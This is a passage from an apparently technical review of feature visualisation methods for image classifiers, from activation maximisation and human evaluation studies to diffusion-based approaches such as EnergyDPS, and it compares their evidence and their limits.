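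With photographs as references, participants were about 80% accurate for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and vision transformers, were somewhat harder. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but this did not predict how well people understood their units from photographs. With synthetic images, people appeared to understand the units of more accurate networks less well.

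Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all seven networks for which the team tested both. The team left out synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such images.

Synthetic images helped people most for GoogLeNet and for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. They helped significantly more for this robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. This fits the explanation of noise in activation maximisation, because small, meaningless changes to an image are less able to raise the activation in a network trained to resist them. Photographs still helped far more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

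GoogLeNet may have had an advantage because researchers developed the method for it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings chosen for GoogLeNet did not suit other networks well, and that the best weight for the diversity term could differ between two units in the same layer. For each unit, they therefore searched for the largest weight at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. This made the comparison between networks fairer, but may have made the images harder to interpret, since a strong reward for diversity can add unrelated details. The procedure was also slow, taking between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card to generate one set of images.

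Participants were usually more accurate when they felt more certain about photographs, but with synthetic images this was true for at most two networks. A person who misreads a synthetic image may therefore not notice the mistake.

The researchers then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, by using photographs from less extreme parts of a unit's range. The strongly activating ones now came from around the 99th percentile, which means they still activated the unit more than about 99% of ImageNet images do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with photographic ones. The reference images had taught people to recognise a unit's very strongest inputs, but this helped little with inputs that were even slightly weaker.

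Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder test as fair. They found that the distribution of activation levels has a single peak and a smooth tail, so they expected the less extreme photographs to show the same kind of behaviour as the extreme ones. This does not quite follow, because cats and cars can activate a unit at overlapping levels and produce the same smooth curve. Some of the harder photographs may have shown a facet missing from the reference images, but that omission would be a real weakness of the references, and the low scores would still reflect it.

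### Automated tests

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human subjects would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data to help others develop automated measures that agree with human answers. Their own first two ideas for such a measure failed because people were no better at understanding units that responded to one small area of an image, or units that responded only rarely.

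*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead analyses the meaning of a unit's example images. It represents their content numerically, then calculates scores such as "clarity", which measures how easily a viewer could find the examples' common theme, and "polysemanticity", which measures whether they contain several distinct themes. The paper also compares these scores with human perception in user studies.

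Researchers studying language models have replaced the human participant with another model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a language model first describes a feature from the inputs that activate it. A second stage scores the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations, and a third combines the scores for many features. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-4. A later system from EleutherAI, a research group, cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly through an easier test in which a model only has to detect which inputs activate the feature, similar to asking a person to choose between two photographs.

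These systems score written descriptions of language features, so their results don't show how useful synthetic images are. A similar automated participant could test thousands of image filters, but researchers would first have to check its answers against human ones. A model trained mainly on photographs might have even more trouble with synthetic images than people do, and its results would then exaggerate the advantage of dataset examples.

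### What the tests mean for PPGN

The studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues all used the 2017 method, and Borowski and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other methods. PPGN could well score higher when people choose between two photographs, because its images look more like photographs. But a higher score would be hard to interpret. If a filter detects feathers and the generator adds a beak, the beak would help participants match one bird to another even though the filter doesn't detect beaks. The occlusion test would be a better comparison, because participants who wrongly believed that the filter detects beaks could then give a wrong answer.

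Gale and colleagues' result for PPGN, fewer than 5% of hidden units, isn't directly comparable with Borowski's 82% because the two studies measured different things. Gale's participants had to agree on what a unit's images showed, whereas Borowski's only had to match images, which people can do by colour, texture or the direction of lines without being able to name what they recognised. Borowski's team looked through individual trials and were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly. A score of 82% therefore doesn't mean that people understood 82% of the channels. To compare the priors directly, researchers would have to show people both methods' images of the same filters and ask the same questions about each.

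## What the images leave out of a filter's behaviour

Clearer images might have raised the scores in the human tests, but even perfectly clear images that activated their filters very strongly would have some limits. An optimised image shows one input and the filter's response to it, whereas a filter in use responds, strongly or weakly, to every photograph the network receives.

### How a network processes optimised images

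Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes optimised images the way it does photographs. If the image for the "tabby cat" output contains whatever makes the network recognise tabby cats, it should activate many of the same units in each layer as photographs of them do.

They tested the 2017 method on GoogLeNet's output units, for which we know the intended class. For each pair of images, they listed all the activations in a layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. This measure compares the activations' ranks, so it depends on which units respond more than others, not on how much more. Suppose four units have activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0 for one image and 30, 8, 9 and 1 for another. The middle two have swapped ranks, so the correlation is 0.8. It would be 1 if the order were the same and around 0 if the orders were unrelated.

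A raw correlation is hard to judge, because even a cat and an aeroplane may both appear against a blue sky. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made three comparisons in each layer:

- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- an optimised image and a photograph of its class

They rescaled the results so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. If the raw correlations in some layer were 0.30 for same-class photographs, 0.10 for different-class photographs and 0.12 for the optimised image, the optimised image would score (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

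The test covered GoogLeNet's 138 layers and sub-layers, with ten randomly chosen classes and ten optimised images for each. The researchers used only photographs that the network classified correctly, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. They estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years.

In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that photographs of a class were about as dissimilar to the optimised images for that class as to photographs of unrelated things. The score rose in the last third, as expected near the output that the search had maximised. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful image might differ from photographs in its edges and textures, but the low scores continued into layers that respond to parts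 of objects. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar image would fail the test. The researchers repeated the comparison with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, which contains only photographs of objects outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subjects therefore can't explain the result, but an unfamiliar style still might, since both collections consist of photographs.

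Layout may also account for part of the gap. The comparison counts each filter's activation at each position separately, which gives 802,816 activations in the largest layer. A cat's ear in the corner and the same ear in the centre therefore register as different activations. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, while activation maximisation often scatters pieces of it across the frame. The test covered only output units, so it is indirect evidence about hidden filters.

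PPGN's images would probably score higher because they look more like photographs, but a high score would not prove them accurate. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the test, although the cow has no effect on the unit.

### What the strongest input can guarantee

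Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images are misleading while its accuracy hardly changes. They then proved a set of theorems about when such images are guaranteed to be informative.

The theorems assume a perfect search, which finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations. A decoder receives these two inputs and their activations, and must predict the unit's activation a(x) for every other input x. The decoder can be any rule, including a person's judgement. Inputs and activations lie between 0 and 1.

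One simple rule is to predict the value halfway between the highest and lowest activations every time. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that, for many families of functions, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every unit a in the family, the family contains a unit a′ with the same strongest and weakest inputs and the same activations for them, such that

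max |a′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (a_max − a_min) / 2

Here D(x) is the decoder's prediction for input x, and the maximum is over all inputs.

Two small units with a single input number show why:

a₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and a₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

Both have an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the decoder receives the same information about each and has to make the same predictions. But at x = 0.5, the activation is 0 for a₁ and 1 for a₂. Any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Each function has a flat stretch, so its highest or lowest input is not unique, but a very slight slope would fix this and barely change the argument.)

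Both units are tiny neural networks, and neither activation ever falls as x rises. Knowing these facts about a unit therefore doesn't help the decoder. The full results are:

| What the decoder knows about the unit | Can it always predict the activation? | Can it always tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
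| It consists of linear pieces, as ReLU networks do | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

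The result for a weighted sum of several inputs differs from that of Erhan's group, who had shown that a first-layer unit's best input is proportional to its filter. Erhan's group fixed the norm of the whole input, but here each input number has its own limits of 0 and 1. The search pushes every number to one limit or the other, which shows whether its weight is positive or negative but not how large it is. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the input could make such units predictable again.

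These worst-case results concern the single input for which the prediction is furthest off, and they allow any unit in the family, however unlikely training is to produce it. The researchers note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces such units. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee for an unknown unit, but do not show that any particular interpretation is wrong. PPGN's face detector may well detect faces. Borowski's participants could also be right in 82% of trials without contradicting the theorems, because the way people read images may happen to suit the units that training produces.

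Seeing more images would not guarantee correct predictions of a filter's activation on other images, because two simple functions can share the same five or ten peaks and behave very differently nearby. The same limit applies to top dataset examples and presumably to PPGN's samples. In practice, a varied set of images still helps to rule out wrong guesses. A researcher who has the network can also run any photograph through it and read the activation instead of predicting it.

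The theory suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units that already had human interpretability scores. They started searches from each unit's top photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. Units with straighter first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human scores). But interpretability was unrelated to how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, so the researchers treat the result as very preliminary evidence.

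They still consider optimised images useful for studying hidden units. They recommend using the images to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses. They also recommend always combining the images with other methods, such as dataset examples.

### The middle of the range

Most photographs activate a filter far less strongly than its optimised image does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether the network makes use of these weaker responses. They ablated every channel in ResNet-50, one at a time, by setting its output to zero, and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then calculated how much of each channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

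| Images included, starting with the strongest activation | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 100 images accounts, on average, for nearly eight times as much of the effect as a typical image, but together they account for only 1.5% of it because they make up 0.2% of the collection. The figures may overstate the importance of weak responses, because Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of all changes in the loss, whether ablation raised or lowered it. Tiny changes on thousands of images can add up to a large total without affecting many classifications.

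Leaving out a filter's weaker responses would also matter less if they came from fainter versions of the same pattern. This is roughly true of channel 140 in ResNet-50's last group of layers, which responds to different types of bird at different levels. But channel 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to dog-like animals. A search for the strongest input would probably show the snow and leave out the dogs, however clear the image was.

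Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations across the whole range. Their formula for channel 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each concept's value is the probability that it appears in the image. An image that certainly shows skis and none of the other concepts would have a predicted activation of 2.60. Anyone can measure the formula's error by comparing its predictions with the real activations for new images. However, the formula can only include concepts from a predefined list, so it may miss a texture or shape that has no name.

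*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It finds that a unit's activations for each concept roughly follow a bell curve, with different averages for different concepts. It therefore links each concept to a range of activations around that concept's average, rather than to the whole unit. The ranges can overlap, and widening them includes more of a concept's activations but also more from other concepts.

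For image networks, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's method can show these ranges as pictures, such as those of the people and dogs that activated the face unit at different levels.

Even near the top of the range, images with higher activations are not always more informative. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts brain activity. Across repeated runs targeting a face-selective region, the image with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This is reasonable for a region known to respond to faces, but with an unfamiliar filter, researchers could choose the image that best fits their guess.

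### What suppresses a unit

An optimised image shows what raises a unit's activation but not what lowers it, because the search removes anything that does. Suppression is a large part of what networks compute. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found that slightly more than half the weights were negative in each of the ImageNet networks they examined.

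Suppose p measures how clearly an image shows a reddish coat and q measures how clearly it shows a spaniel's snout, both from 0 to 1. One unit computes 3p and another computes 3p − 2q. Both reach their highest activation, 3, for an image with a clear reddish coat and no spaniel's snout. Activation maximisation could therefore return the same image for both, even though a snout lowers only the second unit's activation. For a photograph that shows both features with p = q = 1, the activations are 3 and 1.

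In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Their example is an output for Irish setters that also depends on the absence of another breed's snout. They report that encoded absences are common and that ImageNet classifiers use them, especially to tell similar classes apart.

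To visualise an encoded absence, they run the search in reverse and look for the input with the lowest activation:

x* = arg min a(x)

Here a(x) is the activation before the ReLU, because the ReLU sets every negative value to zero. Hesse and colleagues tried this on a small network they built by hand from a model of how flies detect motion. One output added left-to-right motion and subtracted right-to-left motion. The inputs with the highest activation did not show the subtraction, but minimising the activation revealed it. This demonstrates the principle under easy conditions, since the researchers knew the answer in advance.

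Minimisation is less straightforward for real hidden filters. Hamblin and colleagues argue that the size of a negative activation matters little, because the ReLU discards it. In their view, negative weights are useful because they stop a unit from responding when it otherwise would. They therefore study "maximally tense images", which contain features that strongly excite the unit and others that strongly inhibit it.

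A curve detector in GoogLeNet responds to curves facing one way and is suppressed by curves facing the other way. If an image contains both, contributions of +5 and −5.2 from the previous layer might add up to −0.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. A plain patch of colour also gives zero, because it contains no curves. Without the negative weights, the detector would respond to the first image, so only that image shows what those weights do.

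Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether people could work out what suppresses a feature from what excites it. They took 15 features from each of three GoogLeNet layers. Each feature was a direction found by clustering the activations, rather than a single channel. Each of the 48 participants saw six photographs that strongly excited a feature, and had to pick from nine others the one that excited it most and the one that suppressed it most.

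Participants identified the exciting photograph well in all three layers, but they were significantly better at finding the suppressing photograph in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, the suppressing image is roughly the exciting image with its colours reversed, much as the filter [1, 0, −1] responds negatively to a reversed edge. In later layers, the two kinds of image often have no visible relation, so a person who correctly interprets a filter's optimised image still has little basis for guessing what suppresses the filter.

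Images that both excite and suppress a filter strongly can also mislead. In GoogLeNet's deeper layers, the same photographs often produced large positive and negative contributions to many different features. Hamblin and colleagues think this may be due to superposition, in which unrelated features share units and interfere with each other. The negative weights may only be cancelling that interference, so a dog's face that strongly suppresses a filter may have nothing to do with what the filter detects.

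Adding the minimising image does not restore the guarantee that Geirhos and colleagues looked for, because the decoder in their theorems already has it.

### Whether later layers use the unit

The search for a hidden filter's preferred image uses only the layers up to that filter. If the later layers' weights on the filter's output were all zero, the filter would not affect the network's answers, but the search would return the same image. Finding out whether the network uses the filter requires an intervention such as ablation.

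*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the effect of ablating units with how selective they were for one class. Its selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 8 for its preferred class and 2 for the rest has an index of 0.6. There was little relation between this index and the loss of accuracy after ablation. Units with no clear preference were as likely to be important as highly selective ones, which cast doubt on the value of finding preferred inputs for single units.

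*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 equally common classes, so if removing a unit destroyed the network's ability to recognise one class, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the paper measured accuracy separately for each class, a unit's selectivity predicted its importance for particular classes reasonably well.

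This relation may still be weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of both results, reports a correlation with an absolute value of about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class. Selectivity would then account for only about 5% of the variation in that drop. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

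Ablating one unit at a time can also miss units that the network uses. If two filters both detect fur, removing either may change very little because the other remains, while removing both could seriously impair the network. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that ablating many units together, unlike ablating single units, had suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

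To test whether networks need class-selective units, researchers trained networks with an extra loss term that discouraged class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need these units to work well, and in some cases learning them made performance worse.

These experiments show that a filter's importance has to be tested separately from the clarity of its image. Filters with clear images may still be important, because clarity and class selectivity are different properties. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges may have an easily recognisable image yet respond about equally to photographs of nearly every class, which would give it a selectivity index close to zero.

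The face detector visualised with PPGN is a good candidate for such a test, because ImageNet has no general class for people and the images don't show what the network uses the filter for. A researcher could ablate the filter and record the change in accuracy for each class, including dog breeds and objects that people often wear or hold. If no class were affected, the next step would be to ablate it together with other filters that respond to faces, in case they had compensated for its loss.

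## Diffusion models as the prior and learned features as the target

Ablation can show that a network uses a filter, but someone still has to guess what the filter detects, and a readable picture helps. By 2023 the usual method for making such pictures, the frequency-based one from *Feature Visualization*, worked poorly on the newest networks. Researchers tried better priors, first without a generator and then with diffusion models. Some also began to visualise features that a second network had learned to pick out of a whole layer, instead of filters.

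### Fixing the strength of every frequency

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the 2017 method on a vision transformer to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then measured the average strength of each frequency. The images had much more fine detail than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem. The 2017 method only slows the growth of fine patterns, and Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks these patterns eventually appear anyway.

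Their method, MACO, prevents such growth. Each wave pattern in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases. Fel and colleagues chose to vary phase because experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects mainly from it.

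For example, the four-pixel rows 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 both contain every frequency with a magnitude of 1, so the search can turn one into the other by changing only phases. It cannot reach 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, which has the same norm but contains only the highest frequency.

This restriction could be a problem for some hidden filters. For example, the preferred image of a filter that detects fine stripes has most of its strength at one high frequency, and MACO cannot produce such stripes across the whole frame. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to differ from photographs in its frequencies.

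A comparison of MACO with the 2017 method used three networks and 500 class images for each. Six other classifiers all recognised MACO's images more accurately, whichever network the images were made from. For the images made from a ResNet, MobileNet's accuracy was 93% with MACO and 36% with the older method. The two methods were much closer on FID, which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from photographs (313 for MACO and 318 for the older method, where lower is better).

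MACO's images were more natural, but they did not activate their units as strongly as other images could. On one vision transformer, removing the random crops and noise that MACO applies during the search raised the average activation from about 5 to about 12, but made the images less like photographs.

Fel and colleagues also repeated the occlusion test, in which people choose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. The 174 participants chose correctly more often with MACO's images than with those from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over having no images. However, every unit in the study was an output unit, so the result is only indirect evidence about hidden filters.

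### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* matches a new image to real images that strongly activate the unit, instead of searching for a high activation. It adjusts the new image until the image's activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the real images. For a hidden unit, the real images are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

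VITAL compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the new image, and 0, 2 and 7 in a real one. VITAL pairs the largest value with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, which gives the new image the targets 7, 0 and 2. The average squared difference is then (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2, and the search reduces it by gradient descent.

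This discourages the repeated fragments that activation maximisation tends to produce. If a beak detector is active at one position in real photographs, an image with six beaks has too many high activations. But sorting discards the positions, so this loss doesn't require the beak to be on the head. VITAL's developers report that it has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, as do the methods they compared it with.

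A hidden unit's top patches also contain things that have no effect on it, such as the grass behind an animal whose ear the unit detects. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes this score by dividing the unit's activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. A channel that responds to grass may be very active but have almost no relevance to the ear detector.

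VITAL's class images were much easier to recognise than MACO's. For images made from ResNet-50, CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. ResNet-50 recognised 99.9% of VITAL's images but only 29% of MACO's. MACO's 29% is hard to reconcile with the good results that Fel and colleagues had reported for a similar network. The two teams used different image sizes and probably other settings too, so such comparisons seem to depend a good deal on who runs the competing method.

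In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's images of hidden units were rated closer than MACO's to the photographs that activate those units. This result partly follows from VITAL's method, which constructs each image to match such photographs. In a fairer task, participants described class images in their own words without seeing the label, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class.

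Like Multifaceted Feature Visualization, VITAL can miss a facet that its real images don't show.

### What a diffusion model supplies

Neither method produces photorealistic images. VITAL suggests using diffusion models to achieve photorealism, but warns that a generative model could add details of its own.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, at every level from a slight grain to pure static. To generate an image, it starts with static and removes a little of the noise at a time. Its corrections supply the gradient of log p(x), as the denoising autoencoder's did in PPGN. The autoencoder's corrections were only reliable near realistic inputs, but a diffusion model also trains on images that are almost entirely noise, so its corrections are useful from the first step.

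Many diffusion models also accept a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, the best known, uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into lists of numbers that guide each denoising step.

### Searching for a prompt

*Diffexplainer* (2024) uses the prompt in the way that DGN-AM uses its code. If G(t) is the image that the diffusion model draws for a prompt t, the method searches for

t* = arg max a(G(t))

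where a is the activation of a hidden unit. For an output class, it minimises the classification error instead. The gradient passes from the unit back through the image and the diffusion model to the prompt. The search adjusts the prompt's numbers directly, so the result need not correspond to any words. Such a prompt is known as a soft prompt.

In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) wanted prompts that people could read. They write a sentence with gaps, and BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills them. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and this image produces the activation in the network under study. The search adjusts only a soft prompt placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words BERT fills in.

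The gradient has to pass back through a long chain of computation in this arrangement, and in early experiments it was often too weak to have much effect. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore record the words that have produced the highest average activation so far, and add a second objective that rewards BERT for choosing them again. At the end, another model examines the images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. Carnemolla and colleagues call DEXTER "data-free" because the user doesn't have to supply any photographs, although BERT and Stable Diffusion were trained on very large collections of text and images.

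In one study, 100 participants compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs on which a heat map marked the area that mattered to a unit. They more often matched DEXTER's images to the photographs by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture and colour. We might expect this if putting a unit's preference into words loses some visual detail.

### What prompts leave out

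*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) argues that this loss is serious for hidden units. A prompt-based method can only produce images that some prompt describes. "Golden retriever" is easy to write in a prompt, but a hidden unit may respond to a particular curve or mesh that has no name.

They prove that restricting the search to prompts can never bring the images closer to natural ones at a given average activation, and will usually take them further away. But this is true of any restriction, so the proof does not show that the images end up much further away.

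In their experiments, DEXTER's best image for one hidden feature of DINOv3, a large image network, had an activation of only 1.4, whereas the other methods reached about 15. This comparison covers a single feature, and the team ran DEXTER, a competitor's method, on a task that its developers had not emphasised. DiffExplainer's soft prompts reached high activations, averaging 15.3 over 100 features, but its images often showed something quite different from the photographs and the other methods' images.

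The evidence against prompts made of real words is one clear failure. Soft prompts can activate hidden features strongly and still give a misleading impression of them. Both results fit the claim that prompts are a poor way to describe hidden units, but neither is a large-scale test.

### Steering by the activation itself

Zhou and colleagues' own method, EnergyDPS, has no prompt. It uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and aims to draw samples from the distribution

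q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the activation of the unit or feature, and β sets how much the activation counts. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose there are only two types of image. Type A makes up 90% of natural images and has an activation of 0, and type B makes up 10% and has an activation of 3. With β = 1, A has a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and B has a weight of 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.01. B's share of the total weight is therefore 2.01 / 2.91, or about 69%.

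| β | Share of type B | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 69% | 2.07 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.93 |

A hard threshold, such as "keep only images with an activation above 2", would give type B a share of 100%.

The formula gives the distribution closest to that of natural images among all image distributions with an average activation of 2.07. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. By this measure, EnergyDPS changes the natural distribution no more than is necessary to reach the chosen activation.

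PPGN's target for a hidden filter is very similar to that of EnergyDPS. It multiplies p(x) by the filter's softmax probability, exp(a) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). With β = 1, the numerator is the same as in EnergyDPS, but PPGN also divides by the sum of the exponentiated activations of all the channels at that position. EnergyDPS therefore does not penalise an image for activating other filters more strongly, and its push towards higher activation does not weaken once the filter is ahead of them. EnergyDPS still depends on the scale of the activations, but doubling β compensates for halving them all.

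EnergyDPS generates an image as follows:

1. Start with pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate what the clean image would look like.
3. Run this estimate through the network under study and compute s.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, which also adds a little fresh noise.
5. Move the image slightly in the direction that increases s, and return to step 2.

The network under study receives the estimated clean image because it was never meant to process images full of noise.

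Like PPGN, EnergyDPS only approximates its target. Exact sampling would need the gradient of an unknown quantity at each noise level, so EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient of s, with s evaluated on the estimated clean image. It also switches off the push whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. So if 69% of its samples show type B, we can't conclude that the share at β = 1 would be exactly 69%. But its noise has the strength that the diffusion model requires, so random noise is a real source of variety in its images, unlike in PPGN's final version.

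### The case against top images and single maxima

Zhou and colleagues use the same theory to criticise the two most common ways of studying a unit, one of which is to retrieve the dataset examples that activate it most.

They mainly object that a cut-off admits many images that only just exceed it. If the number of photographs above a given activation falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every extra unit of activation, then 39% of the photographs above any cut-off lie within half a unit of it. Under EnergyDPS's formula with β = 0.5, the figure is 22%. Moving the cut-off slightly can also replace many of the selected images, whereas a small change in β changes all the probabilities only slightly.

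Zhou and colleagues tested these predictions on an artificial distribution of four clusters of points in a plane. With the average activation fixed at 7, the hard cut-off moved 62% of the original distribution's probability elsewhere, and the soft version moved 51%. The soft version's advantage can be small, though. At a lower average activation of 5, the two had almost the same share of points near the cut-off.

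The soft version can also produce samples that do not activate the unit at all, such as the 31% that are of type A in the two-type example at β = 1. A viewer would need to see each image's activation to know which samples matter. By contrast, the unit responds strongly to every image in a top-nine list, if it responds strongly to anything in the collection.

A more fundamental criticism of maximisation is that, in high dimensions, the most probable point of a distribution can be unlike anything the distribution usually produces. For example, the most probable list of 1,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is all zeros, yet a random list almost always has a norm close to 31.6. An input that maximises activation minus a penalty may be atypical in the same way, even if the penalty describes natural images well. Sampling avoids this problem if the sampler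 draws from the distribution accurately.

### Tests on DINOv3

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 100 features that a type of sparse autoencoder had learned from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents the layer's activations using a few entries from a long learned list. The team adjusted each method so that its images activated each feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most.

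QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of image quality. In a separate test, four people and two AI models looked at four images for each feature, without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear that common element was, from 1 to 4.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity, people | Clarity, GPT-5.4 | Clarity, Gemini |
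|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All four people rated EnergyDPS highest, but its lead over MACO varied widely. One person gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. The individual ratings also don't quite produce the published averages. They average 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which reverses the published order of the lower two but leaves EnergyDPS well ahead.

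The MACO baseline is also somewhat doubtful. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a search that changes pixels directly. Fel and colleagues' MACO changes only phases, so the table may not show how that method would have performed.

A high clarity rating means that people could see a common theme, but they may still be unable to predict what activates the feature. The high activations show that the feature responds to the images, but nobody tested whether the raters had identified what it responds to.

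The prior's influence was clear when the team replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. A face model should be a poor prior for visualising features of candles or tennis balls. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 but stayed above the scores for MACO and DiffExplainer, and NRQM hardly changed. The quality scores are therefore a poor measure of how well an image represents its feature.

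In another test, Zhou and colleagues kept a feature's activation between 16 and 18 while also steering the images towards a written description of a great white shark. The content of the images changed greatly, and they use this to warn against adding a second objective. The result also shows that the activation does not determine much of an image's content, which the diffusion model has to supply in ordinary use.

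The team accepts that explanations depend on the chosen prior. A model of natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on. EnergyDPS is also slow, taking 96 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, compared with 48 for the MACO baseline and 217 for DiffExplainer. The paper lists 4,252 seconds for retrieving photographs, which requires running all of ImageNet through the network. But a single run can record the activations of every unit, so the time per unit is much lower when someone studies many of them.

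### Why a filter may be the wrong target

All these methods can visualise an ordinary filter, but Zhou and colleagues mostly chose not to, because of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. When a network has more features to represent than units, it represents each feature with its own combination of activations.

Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent cats, cars and fruit. It could use these activations:

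| Content of the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Fruit | 0.71 | 0.71 |

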